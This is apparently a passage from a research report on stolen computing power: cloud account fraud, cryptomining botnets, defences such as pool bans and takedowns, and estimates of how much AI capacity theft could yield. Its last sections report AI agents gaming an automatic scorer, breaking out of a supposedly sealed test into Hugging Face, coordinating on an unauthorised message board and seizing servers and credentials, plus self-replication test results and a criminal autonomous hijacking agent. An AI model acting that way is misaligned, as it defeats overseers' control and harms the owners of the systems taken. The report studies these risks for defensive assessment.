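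After an alert, AWS and Google both leave it to the customer to take the machines back. In the November campaign, the intruder turned on a setting that normally protects machines from accidental deletion, so customers had to turn it off before they could delete the machines. AWS warns that the setting can also disrupt automatic clean-up tools.

Google offers some customers money if its detection fails. Weiss (2023) reported the launch of the offer on 8 June 2023, with a headline figure of up to $1 million. The terms in Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* are much narrower than that figure suggests:

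- the customer must subscribe to one of the two paid tiers of Google's security product and follow its detection advice;
- only ordinary Linux virtual machines count, so Windows machines and several other Google services don't;
- the customer must file the claim within 30 days of the start of the attack;
- Google pays in cloud credits that expire after 12 months, up to $1 million per customer in any 12-month period;
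- Google pays nothing for costs that arise after it has warned the customer.

An alert that a key has leaked, or another early alert, counts as a warning for this purpose even if no mining has started. A customer who misses that alert on a Friday night may therefore have to pay for the whole weekend's mining. The 30-day limit also excludes attacks that stay hidden for more than a month, which are the worst failures of detection.

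The $1 million is still a meaningful amount, since a thief taking computing at Ho Jun Jia's rate would need about 18 days to use it up. The offer suggests that Google expects to miss few large attacks on the machines it covers. The number of claims Google has paid would be better evidence, but Google doesn't seem to have published it.

### How long intruders keep what they take

The best recent figures for cloud accounts come from Pranavahebbar, who describes the campaign that began in Microsoft's cloud in June 2025. The intruder used the machines to guess passwords and send spam, not to mine cryptocurrency. One group of machines, created from a stolen user account, lasted less than three hours, while another, created from a guest account the intruder had added, lasted a full day. Companies often forget to remove guest accounts, which may be why the second group lasted longer.

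| What the intruder held | Holding time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Cloud accounts** | | |
| Machines started from a stolen user account, 2025 | Under 3 hours | Microsoft's investigation |
| Machines started from a guest account, 2025 | A full day | Microsoft's investigation |
| Ho's accounts, 2017–18 | About 3 months | Court case |
| Parks's accounts, 2021 | About 8 months | Court case |
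| **Servers** | | |
| A Ray cluster, 2025 | At least 22 hours | Researchers watched an intruder's connection |
| Ray clusters in the first ShadowRay campaign | Up to about 6 months | Oldest traces that researchers found |
| **Home and network devices** | | |
| MikroTik routers, 2018–19 | Under 95 days on average | Calculated from internet scans |

The router figure is an upper limit on the average time criminals held a router during the study. If they had held the peak number, 460,618, on every day of the roughly 300-day study, the average across all 1.45 million infected routers would have been 460,618 × 300 ÷ 1.45 million, or about 95 days. Some routers were infected before the study began or stayed infected after it ended, so their full holding times could be longer.

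Ho and Parks kept their accounts for far longer than the intruder in Microsoft's cloud kept either group of machines. One likely reason is that a customer whose account has been taken over has a strong motive to complain, whereas no victim was watching the accounts Parks opened. The providers knew he owed them money, but that alone did not show fraud, because honest customers sometimes pay late too.

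The short times in the 2025 campaign also make the defences look more effective than they were. The intruder often deleted machines after a few hours or a day or two, apparently to leave less evidence, so we can't assume that defenders found every machine that disappeared. Within days, the intruder had started 154 machines across 36 subscriptions (separately billed parts of a cloud account), so losing the machines in one subscription did not end the operation. Replacing machines this quickly works for guessing passwords, but it would be a nuisance for anyone running one long calculation on many machines.

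BetaNews' *Cloud vs. on-premises* reports that in cloud research by Sysdig, the first alerts arrived a median of five minutes after an attacker obtained a credential. The miners in the AWS campaign took up to 10 minutes to start, so an alert that fast could come before mining began. But neither figure measures holding time, which lasts until the intruder is removed. The people waiting for Sysdig's alerts were also security researchers.

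At the other extreme, ITPro's *Every hour ransomware goes undetected drastically increases its potential blast radius* gives a median of about 10 or 11 days from break-in to detection, using figures from Mandiant. These figures cover intrusions of every kind and may not reflect how long miners go undetected, because victims rarely hire expensive investigators to find them.

All these figures exclude undetected intrusions. If half of all hijacked servers were cleaned within a week and nobody ever noticed the other half, a study of known cases would report a holding time of less than a week. The bias is probably worst for home computers and neglected servers, whose owners get no cloud bill to alert them. The best evidence for those machines is how long the operations that hijack them have lasted. The botnet Prometei, which mainly mines Monero and steals credentials, reportedly dates from 2016,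 and Trend Micro says it had compromised over 10,000 systems by early 2023. But an operation can last that long while constantly losing machines if it keeps infecting new ones.

### Banning miners from their pools

Mining pools can stop a thief's income by refusing to serve the thief's wallet. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* describes an attempt to do this to Smominru, a botnet of more than 526,000 Windows machines, most of them probably servers. Proofpoint and its partners counted the machines by sinkholing, which means taking over some of the internet addresses that infected machines contact for instructions.

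Proofpoint asked the pool MineXMR to ban Smominru's wallet. The pool took several days to act, after which the operators registered new domains and began mining to a different wallet at the same pool. Proofpoint thinks the operators may have lost control of a third of the botnet, or about 175,000 machines, but it is unclear how much of that loss came from the ban and how much from the sinkholing.

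The botnet was still spreading in August 2019. *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet* (Harpaz, 2019) reports 90,000 newly infected machines that month, based on records from one of the attackers' servers. It also gives a rate of 4,700 infections a day, or about 146,000 a month. Repeat infections may explain some of the difference, because a quarter of the victims were infected again. They had presumably removed the malware without fixing the weak password or outdated software that let it in.

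Akamai found a way to get criminal miners banned without waiting for a pool to act on a complaint. Checking miners' results takes pools effort, so most temporarily ban anyone who keeps submitting wrong ones. Akamai's researchers connected to a criminal's mining proxy, posing as a victim, and submitted wrong results, which the proxy passed on to the pool. The pool banned the proxy, and every victim that depended on it stopped mining.

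The operation Akamai chose had been active for six years. The proxy's hash rate fell from 3.3 million hashes a second to zero, which would have cost the operator about $26,000 a year. The operation survived, but Akamai reports that its total income fell by 76%, from almost $50,000 a year to $12,000. That drop of $38,000 is larger than the proxy's share, so something else must also have reduced the income, though Akamai doesn't explain what.

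Akamai used another pool rule against a smaller operation that had no proxy. The pool bans a wallet for an hour if more than 1,000 machines log in under it, so the researchers sent that many logins themselves. Mining stopped, then recovered once they ended the logins.

Neither method gives owners back control of their machines. The malware stays in place, and the operator can switch the infected machines to another pool or give them a different job. A ban also has no effect on a thief who uses the computing power for something other than mining, because there is no pool to ban them from.

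### Taking over a botnet's control servers

Seizing the servers that control a botnet can cut the operator off from all the machines at once, but those machines stay infected and may be vulnerable to the next criminal. In 2019 the French police and the antivirus company Avast went further with Retadup, a botnet that mined Monero. They replaced its control server with one that made the malware delete itself from each computer that connected. The method relied on a flaw in the malware's design, so it won't work on every botnet.

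Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counts active botnet control servers worldwide. The number rose from 13,720 in the second half of 2024 to 21,425 in the second half of 2025, then fell by 30% to 14,952 in the first half of 2026. The number of servers for Aisuru, a botnet made up largely of home routers and cameras, fell by 42%.

This is limited evidence of progress, because the count covers botnets of every kind, most of which do not mine, and one server may control ten machines or a million. In the same report, by contrast, the number of .com domains that botnets used for control more than doubled, from 4,287 to 9,285. Control servers running Cobalt Strike, a commercial security testing tool that criminals often misuse, fell by 2,341, while those running Sliver, a free tool of the same kind, rose by 1,104. If all the new Sliver servers belonged to criminals who had given up Cobalt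 Strike, the switch would account for a little under half of the Cobalt Strike decline. Spamhaus doesn't know whether takedowns or the criminals' own choices caused that decline.

### Prosecution comes years later

Prosecutions have been too slow to recover any computing power. Courts sentenced Ho about four years after AWS suspended his account, and Parks four years after his fraud ended.

It is hard to tell whether such cases deter anyone, because deterrence depends on the chance of being caught as well as the sentence, and nobody seems to have published the share of computing thieves who face charges. Ho and Parks were unusually easy to pursue because they dealt with the providers for months and ran up debts in the millions. Any one police force has much less reason to investigate a botnet operator who earns $50,000 a year from thousands of victims in different countries.

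### Did the abuse fall or only move?

ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign that broke into Ray clusters, is one small example of how attackers respond when a host removes their software. The group behind it kept its software in a GitLab repository, which the hijacked machines checked for a new version every 15 minutes. Lumelsky and Elbaz reported the repository, and GitLab removed it on 5 November 2025. By 10 November the group had a replacement running on GitHub. GitHub blocked that one on 17 November, and the group opened a new account within two hours.

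The group took up to five days to recover from the first removal and almost no time to recover from the second. Lumelsky and Elbaz suspect that it had automated the process. They consider its second phase more successful than the first, and saw the group reach first place among more than 100 miners in a new pool. Its hash rate kept growing until they reported the group to GitHub. They don't say what happened to the hash rate after that, so we can't tell whether the second removal reduced the group's mining.

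In an abstract for a June 2026 talk, Elbaz and Lumelsky (2026) write that the campaign is still active and growing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they repeat the November count of 230,000 exposed Ray servers and also write that the researchers were able to stop the attack in real time, which is hard to reconcile with continued growth.

The removals show that the group could easily replace a free account for distributing software, but not that it could as easily replace the clusters, which did the computing. If owners had put all the clusters behind firewalls on 17 November, the group could still have opened a new GitHub account that afternoon, but it would have had nothing to run its software on.

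To find out whether a removal reduces abuse, researchers would need to measure the computing that thieves use everywhere, before and after. Suppose one provider removes 1,000 hijacked machines and the thieves take 600 more from its competitors over the following month. The provider would report a complete success, but the total would have fallen by only 400. Researchers would also have to allow for changes in coin prices.

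Many Monero mining pools publish payment records, so researchers could partly measure the effect of each removal by adding up payments to a group's wallets before and after it. They would miss any wallets they didn't know about, so an apparent fall might only mean that the group had switched to a new one. Stolen computing put to other uses leaves no pool payments to add up, so providers would have to combine their own records of which machines intruders used and for how long.

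## How much AI computing does the stolen capacity add up to?

The hijacked processors that mine Monero probably do about as much arithmetic as 20 to 30 H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. A single cloud fraud as large as Ho Jun Jia's could yield several times that much computing today, enough to run dozens of copies of a very large AI model but far too little to train one from scratch in a reasonable time. These are rough conversions, and several of the inputs below are assumptions.

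### From hash rate to AI chips

Nobody seems to have counted the processors that now mine Monero for criminals, but the network's hash rate allows an estimate:

hijacked processors = network hash rate × criminals' share ÷ hash rate of one processor

The network's hash rate was 4.91 billion hashes a second on 25 July 2026, according to Kryptex's *XMR mining pool*, and 6.52 billion on 18 May, according to CoinWarz's *Monero Hashrate Chart*. (A personal web page, *Monero Hashrate*, gives only 2.5 billion for early 2026, but the two dated readings are more trustworthy.) For the criminals' share, the natural starting point is the 4.4% of Monero that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced to malware. The hash rate of one processor is an assumption: 10,000 a second, for a good desktop computer. With the July reading, this gives:

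4.91 billion × 4.4% ÷ 10,000 = about 21,600 processors

An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, judging by the rating quoted in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. If we also assume that a desktop processor does 1 trillion, 990 of them match one H100, and the 21,600 processors equal about 22 H100s. The May reading would give 29.

The H100 figure doesn't depend much on how fast the typical hijacked computer is. If the typical speed were only 2,000 hashes a second, the estimated number of computers would be five times as high, but each would probably do about a fifth as much arithmetic.

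The criminals' share matters much more, and the 4.4% figure predates Monero's switch to RandomX. The switch alone raised the hash rate from 309 million to 952 million hashes a second within a week (FXStreet, *Monero (XMR) hash rate jumped by nearly 200% in seven days*, 2019), because a hash takes a different amount of work under the new algorithm. The hash rate has since grown about fivefold. If criminals had 4.4% of the network in December 2019 and mine no faster now, their share has fallen to about 0.9%.

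Some of the growth probably came from people who bought purpose-built mining machines. WhatToMine's *Monero (XMR)* lists one, released in 2023, that does 212,000 hashes a second, the same as 21 of the assumed desktop processors.

Criminals could also have a larger share than in 2019, so the table goes up to 40%, a deliberately extreme assumption. For comparison, it includes the share of Qubic, a blockchain network that ran a public campaign to mine Monero in 2025 and paid its miners bonuses. Lee and Kim (2025) estimate in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* that Qubic produced an average of 23% of the blocks during the period they studied.

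| Criminals' share | Reason for choosing it | Processors | Raw arithmetic, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | No growth since December 2019 | 4,200 | 4 |
| 4.4% | Share of all coins mined by April 2019 | 21,600 | 22 |
| 23% | As large as Qubic in 2025 | 115,000 | 116 |
| 40% | Extreme assumption | 196,000 | 198 |

These figures use the July hash rate. The May rate would raise them all by a third, so the highest would be about 260 H100s.

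The biggest omission is graphics cards. RandomX runs best on a computer's main processor, so the hash rate doesn't measure what other hardware the machine has. If one in ten of the 21,600 computers had a gaming card capable of 50 trillion operations a second, those 2,160 cards would add the equivalent of about 109 H100s, five times as much as all the main processors together. The hash rate also misses computers that criminals control but don't use for mining. Smominru, the botnet of 526,000 Windows machines, would have equaled about 530 H100s if every machine had matched the assumed desktop and worked nonstop.

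### What a cloud fraud could rent

Suppose Charles Parks had spent his $3.5 million or so of cloud credit entirely on A100s, at the $3 to $4 an hour that Lumelsky and Elbaz give for 2025:

- $3.5 million ÷ $4 = 875,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour);
- $3.5 million ÷ $3 = about 1.17 million GPU-hours;
- his fraud lasted eight months, or about 5,830 hours, so he could have kept 150 to 200 A100s running the whole time.

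He almost certainly had fewer, since nothing in the court record suggests he rented only A100s. The calculation shows what the same credit could buy.

Ho's $5.4 million would pay for 610 to 820 A100s for three months at the same prices, although Nvidia had not yet released the A100 at the time of his fraud. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, counts an A100 as about 0.32 of an H100 in its sales data. Ho's fraud would therefore be equivalent to 190 to 260 H100s today, and Parks's to 47 to 63. Ho, using a stolen identity, could have had about ten times as much AI computing power as all the Monero malware in the 4.4% case.

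These numbers depend a good deal on the price of computing. Hourly rental prices for graphics processors rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the price of an A100 rose by that much, the same fraud would get about a quarter fewer chips. Over longer periods, newer chips tend to make computing cheaper. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the computing a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years.

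A thief who keeps losing machines and taking new ones is harder to assess, because the number held at one moment depends on the holding time. Take a hypothetical thief who captures 50 servers a day, each with eight graphics processors, and keeps each server for two days:

50 servers a day × 2 days × 8 processors = 800 graphics processors at any moment

If the thief lost each server after three hours, as happened to some of the machines in Microsoft's 2025 case, the total would be only 50 graphics processors. If the thief kept each one for three months, as Ho did, it would be nearly 37,000. The larger figure is hard to believe, because somebody would notice a bill of about $2.6 million a day, at $3 an hour for each processor.

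The dollar value of 800 chips is more plausible. If they were A100s, they would cost $57,600 a day, close to the roughly $56,000 a day of computing that AWS supplied to Ho. But Ho persuaded a provider to raise his limits, whereas this thief would have to find 1,500 AI servers a month. The intruder in Microsoft's case started 154 machines of unstated type within days. No published case shows anyone capturing AI servers at the rate this thief would need, so it is better to treat 800 chips as a generous estimate of what a very capable thief could hold by this method.

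### Running a large model and training one

Whether a model will run on stolen hardware depends first on memory. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up one trillion bytes, or 1,000 GB, if each parameter is stored in 8 bits. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and so does the larger version of the A100:

1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 12.5, so at least 13 chips

In practice it would take more, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. AI servers usually hold eight chips, so the realistic minimum is two servers, or 16 chips. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve the memory needed but reduce quality somewhat. Epoch AI finds that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room for further savings.

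At 16 chips per copy, Parks's money could have kept 9 to 12 copies of a trillion-parameter model running, and Ho's could have kept about 38 to 50. The hypothetical thief with 800 chips could run 50. Each copy can answer many requests at once, so this would be a substantial operation. The thief would also need a model, but developers have released some very large ones for anyone to download.

Researchers measure the computing used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have probably exceeded it since, because training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

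Chips rarely reach their full rated speed in training. Assume they manage 40% of it, which is a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster. The calculation for 800 H100s is then:

- 800 × 990 trillion × 40% = about 3.2 × 10^17 operations a second;
- 1.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3.2 × 10^17 = about 50 million seconds, or 19 months, for Claude 3 Opus;
- 5 × 10^26 ÷ 3.2 × 10^17 = about 1.6 billion seconds, or 50 years, for Grok 4.

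With 800 A100s, training would take about 5 years in the first case and 160 years in the second. The thief would have to keep the chips that long, and by the end much better models would be free to download. Downloading an existing free model at the start and adjusting it would make far more sense, because it takes a small fraction of the computing.

### The world's supply of AI chips

Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Data centres had probably installed about 16 million of them, or 12 million if installation takes six months instead of three. The roughly 250 that Ho's fraud would buy today are about 0.0016% of the 16 million.

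The institute measures these totals in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the institute compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. The institute calls the result an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications rather than real performance. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so if desktop processors are no faster on 8-bit numbers, the figures for Monero malware would be half as large on this measure. The A100 figures would not change.

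| Who holds it | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Monero malware at a 4.4% share, 2026 | 11 to 29 |
| Parks's fraud, if spent on A100s | 47 to 63 |
| Ho's fraud, if spent on A100s today | 190 to 260 |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.25 to 2.2 million |
| World, installed by the end of 2025 | 12 to 16 million |

The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and covers research, training and serving customers.

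The smuggled chips are the most interesting comparison because they also reached people the rules were supposed to exclude. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than 2,500 times what Ho's money would rent. Smugglers pay for chips, so sellers want to do business with them, and their customers keep the chips for years. An organisation with plenty of money would probably get far more computing power by buying through intermediaries than by stealing, so the thefts are a better guide to what somebody could get without much money.

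Stolen computing is probably also shrinking as a share of the total. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Theft would have to grow about as fast as the total to keep its share, and there is no evidence that it has. But a small share can still be dangerous, because running a given model takes the same number of chips no matter how many other people buy.

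### Why scattered machines are worth less for AI

Adding up the arithmetic speed of thousands of separate computers makes sense for mining, where each guess is independent, but it can be very misleading for AI. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure even for chips built for AI, because AI work also depends on how fast the hardware moves data.

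A small model avoids most of the difficulty, because it fits on one computer. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 4 GB if each is stored in 4 bits. To produce each token, the computer has to read all 4 GB from memory, so an ordinary desktop that reads 50 GB a second could produce at most about 12 tokens a second. An H100 reads its memory roughly 60 times as fast and does arithmetic about 990 times as fast. If only reading speed mattered, the 21,600 hijacked processors would equal about 360 H100s, not 22. A data centre recovers most of its advantage by answering many people at once, because it can use each read of the weights for all of their answers. Still, someone who wanted thousands of separate copies of a small model would find a botnet more useful than the figure of 22 H100s implies.

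A trillion-parameter model is much harder to run this way. If each hijacked computer had 8 GB of memory to spare, it would take 125 of them to hold one copy. Each computer would do its part of the work and pass the result to the next, and the group would have to go through the whole chain for every token. Suppose each transfer over the internet takes a twentieth of a second:

- 125 transfers × 0.05 seconds = about 6 seconds per token;
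- a 500-token answer would take about 52 minutes, even if the computers did their own work instantly.

The chain could raise its total output by working on several answers at once, but each user would still wait nearly an hour. Inside a data centre, chips that share a model sit next to each other and exchange data over links far faster than a home internet connection.

The chain also breaks easily. If each computer has a 99% chance of staying available for the next hour, the chance that all 125 do is 0.99^125, or about 28%. A miner using the same computers would expect to lose about 1% of its income. The operator could keep spare computers for each part of the model, but each copy would then need two or three times as many computers.

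Interruptions reduce the time a thief can use even good hardware. A miner can start almost immediately because the program is small, but someone running a trillion-parameter model must first copy 1,000 GB onto the servers, which takes about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. A thief who lost the servers after three hours would have had about 47 minutes of use. If the thief kept them for two days, copying would take up less than 5% of the time.

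### How much distributed training changes

Scattered machines are even less suited to ordinary training than to running a model. In training, the machines normally exchange results after every step, and a training run has many thousands of steps. For a model with 32 billion parameters, one full exchange at 16 bits per parameter is 64 GB. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take about seven hours to send that much data, while a server with a 10-gigabit connection would take 51 seconds.

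Newer methods let each group of machines work alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. Another approach is to give the scattered machines a job that needs little communication. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect did this when it made INTELLECT-2 by further training an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Outside contributors' machines generated practice answers, and a central group of machines used the answers to update the model.

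These methods are mostly useful to a thief who has good servers in many accounts. Training a 32-billion-parameter model in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 512 GB. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB, so it could hold the whole model and exchange results with other servers only occasionally. If the provider took that server back, the thief would lose only the work since the last exchange. A home computer with 8 GB to spare couldn't hold the model, so communicating less often wouldn't help.

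The hypothetical thief with 100 such servers could therefore train a model without having them all in one place, which would have been much harder a few years ago. But the methods don't add computing power. Even if the servers lost no time to communication, their 800 A100s would take about five years to do as much computation as went into training Claude 3 Opus.

Purpose-built clusters may also be increasing their advantage over hijacked computers. Epoch AI's index of computing capacity covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. New data-centre chips are therefore improving fastest in memory and communication, where a collection of hijacked computers is weakest.

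## Would access controls hold against a determined adversary?

Access controls probably would not keep a determined adversary out altogether, but they would probably limit what it could steal to a very small share of the world's computing power. How long it could hold on to that share would depend mostly on whether anyone was watching.

### What it means for a control to hold

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a control "holds", because the word can mean at least three things:

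- exclusion, where the adversary gets no access at all;
- a limit on quantity, where the adversary gets some computing power but less than it needs;
- a limit on duration, where the adversary loses the computing power before it can finish the job.

Controls meant to keep adversaries out have the worst record. The PurpleUrchin group opened more than 130,000 cloud accounts, and Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts on its service. A default quota of zero for graphics processors is one partial exception, because opening more accounts is not enough to get around it.

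Limits on quantity have worked better. The amount Ho Jun Jia took would rent the equivalent of only 190 to 260 H100s today. That is enough to run copies of a leading model but far too few to train one, so the same limit could stop an adversary who wants to train a model but not one who wants to run it. In the two largest frauds, the limits failed because the providers agreed to raise them, so a quota's effectiveness depends on how well the provider judges who should get more.

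The results for duration vary the most, from under three hours for some machines in Microsoft's cloud to about eight months for Charles Parks. Losing machines quickly hurts a miner much less than it hurts someone running a large model, but either can make up for the loss by finding replacements. A limit on duration therefore works best when replacements are hard to get.

### Why exclusion fails first

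Exclusion is the hardest standard to meet because the adversary needs only one success. If someone makes *n* independent attempts, and each has a probability *p* of succeeding, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a control stops 99% of attempts, so *p* is 1%, and an attacker makes 300 attempts, which is not many for a group like PurpleUrchin. The chance that all 300 fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. For a 95% chance that all 300 fail, the control would have to let through no more than about one attempt in 5,850.

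In the same example, the defender does better if the aim is to limit how much computing power the adversary gets, rather than to keep the adversary out entirely. The expected number of successes is *n* × *p*, or three. If the provider improves its checks so that *p* falls to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success only falls from 95% to 78%, but the expected number of successes halves, and the adversary's computing power can halve with it.

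However, the formula assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, when in practice providers learn from the attempts they see. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each attempt makes the next one 5% less likely to succeed. However many times the attacker tries, the expected number of successes stays below 1% ÷ 5%, or 0.2, and the chance of at least one success levels off at about 18%.

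Few providers seem to learn that fast. Docker, for example, kept finding new miners after closing thousands of accounts. One provider's lessons may also be of no use to another, so an attacker who switches providers may face the original odds again.

Attackers also reuse their methods, which makes their attempts succeed or fail together. Suppose a method has a 1% chance of getting past a provider's checks, and that if it works once it works every time. Then 300 attempts have a 1% chance of producing 300 accounts and otherwise produce none, so the average is still three. The provider would probably see no fraudulent accounts for a long time and then many at once. PurpleUrchin's accounts probably came from a few methods that kept working rather than from thousands of independent successes.

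The number of different methods this kind of attacker has matters most. With 30 methods that each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 26%. The 95% figure is therefore too high for somebody who repeats one trick at one provider, but more realistic for somebody who tries many approaches at many providers.

### Could a determined adversary do better than the criminals?

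Known thefts may understate how much computing power a determined adversary could take, partly because the most skilled thieves may never have been caught. One reply is that computing on the scale of Ho's fraud costs more than $50,000 a day and somebody eventually gets the bill, so undetected thefts are more likely to be small than enormous.

That reply is convincing for a small business but less so for a company that spends millions on computing. Such a company might not notice an extra $5,000 a day for some time, and even Ho's victim paid some of the fraudulent bills. At $3 an hour each, $5,000 a day would rent about 69 A100s, enough to run four copies of a trillion-parameter model.

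Criminals also stop when mining is no longer profitable. But some miners already use up the quota in the accounts they enter, so a more motivated adversary would gain mainly by finding more accounts or better ones. The resale of stolen AI access gives criminals a reason to take hardware that isn't worth a miner's effort. If that business keeps growing, future crime figures should be a better guide to what a determined adversary could get.

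A more serious problem is that AI work looks like ordinary customer work and lacks the contact with mining pools that exposes many thieves. If the account is fraudulent, no real customer is watching for unfamiliar machines, so the provider alone must judge whether the work is legitimate. A new company that rents graphics processors to run a language model is also the sort of customer many providers want.

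### Could it do worse?

The record may also overstate the danger, because most of the hijacked machines that investigators have counted can mine cryptocurrency but would be nearly useless for running a large model.

The obvious reply is that two good AI servers are enough for a trillion-parameter model. Even a much larger model doesn't always need special connections between servers. Suppose somebody splits a model with 10 trillion parameters across 20 servers with eight H100s each:

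- at 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 10,000 GB, and the servers have 12,800 GB between them;
- each server does its part of the work and passes about 32 KB to the next server for every token;
- a connection that carries 1 GB a second could therefore handle up to about 30,000 tokens a second.

That is an ordinary connection inside a data centre, so the network probably wouldn't stop the thief. The number of chips might, because 20 such servers have 160 H100s, which is not far below the number Ho's fraud would rent today. The thief would also have to keep nearly all of them at the same time, since each holds a different part of the model.

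Another reason to expect a determined adversary to do worse is that good graphics processors are scarce and expensive, so their owners should notice when someone else is using them. A home computer can mine for years without its owner knowing, but a researcher waiting for a cluster has a reason to ask why it's slow. This seems right for busy clusters but less convincing for idle ones, and intruders in the first ShadowRay campaign left traces on Ray clusters going back about six months.

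Which of these considerations matters more depends on how much computing the adversary needs. The record of known thefts probably understates the risk from an adversary who needs two good servers for a week, because a theft that small looks like normal business. If the adversary needs thousands of connected chips for months, the record probably overstates the risk, since no known thief has come close to taking that much.

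### Money, patience and aim

Different adversaries would run into different controls.

| Adversary | Money | Patience | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Usually little | Low for most, years for a few | Income |
| State-backed group | Plenty | Probably high | Computing power, or secrecy about who is using it |
| AI system acting on its own | None at first | Unclear | Unclear, perhaps finishing a task or continuing to run |

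The small charges that deter miners would not deter a state-backed group. Such a group would have little reason to steal computing that it could buy through intermediaries, though it might steal to hide its identity or to reach a model that it could not buy openly. Its patience would make it especially hard for quota reviewers to detect, because a front company that had paid its bills for two years would resemble a good customer in most respects.

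There is little direct evidence on whether access controls would hold against a determined adversary. The closest case on record is Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese AI developers, but those are companies, and they allegedly paid resellers for access.

Criminals have begun to use AI in ways that could let them sustain long attacks with little human effort. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an AI agent that the security company Symantec found in the summer of 2026. Its operators designed it to use strangers' AI models without paying, to break into other systems and to install cryptocurrency miners. Their instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

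Symantec captured the instructions with a decoy server that did not run the attackers' tools, so the case is evidence of what the operators wanted, not of what the agent achieved. Symantec did not report the number of victims, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. Symantec thinks the operators meant the agent to sustain itself, with each theft able to pay for the next, but it found that none of the individual techniques was new.

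Even old techniques become more dangerous when someone can repeat them cheaply. If each independent attempt has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, 300 attempts have a 3% chance of at least one success, while 20,000 attempts have an 86% chance. A person might give up long before 20,000 attempts, but an AI agent can keep going as long as somebody else is paying for the model it runs on.

### What AI systems have done in tests

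AI systems have rapidly improved at getting computing power for themselves, at least in tests that use simplified tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The models were best at obtaining computing power and money. They were weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step undetected. It had not seen evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

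The models did especially badly on identity checks. In the first published results, from April 2025, UK AISI found that all of them failed to fool a simple check with a made-up identity. It expected newer models to do much better because image generators had improved since the test. An identity check that stopped the AI systems of early 2025 may therefore not stop those of 2026.

The April 2025 results also depended partly on repeated attempts. The best model scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but UK AISI counted a success if any of ten tries worked. If each try had the same, independent chance of success, a 6.7% chance per try would be enough to reach 50%. A real cloud provider might notice the failed tries before one succeeded.

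An AI system trying to copy itself would have to succeed at every stage. With a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Ten independent tries at the whole sequence would raise its chance of at least one success to about 75%. These numbers are only illustrative, because 60% is an average on simplified tasks and the real chances would be lower.

The models in these tests had all come out by October 2025. Since then, newer ones have broken into real companies' systems.

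### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet.

The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI did not pay the researchers, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They had only six days on its premises and relied heavily on AI to read the agents' records.

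The agents were mainly trying to cheat. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) mentions that some agents also sought shared infrastructure or credentials. That is some evidence of agents seeking resources, but only to pass the test.

Whether they took computing power depends on how strictly one uses the term. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server "workers", which may have shared a smaller number of physical machines. They also gained administrator-level access to a group of Hugging Face's machines and relayed traffic through a container that somebody else had rented from the cloud company Modal. This was illicit compute, because those machines did work for an intruder without their owners' consent.

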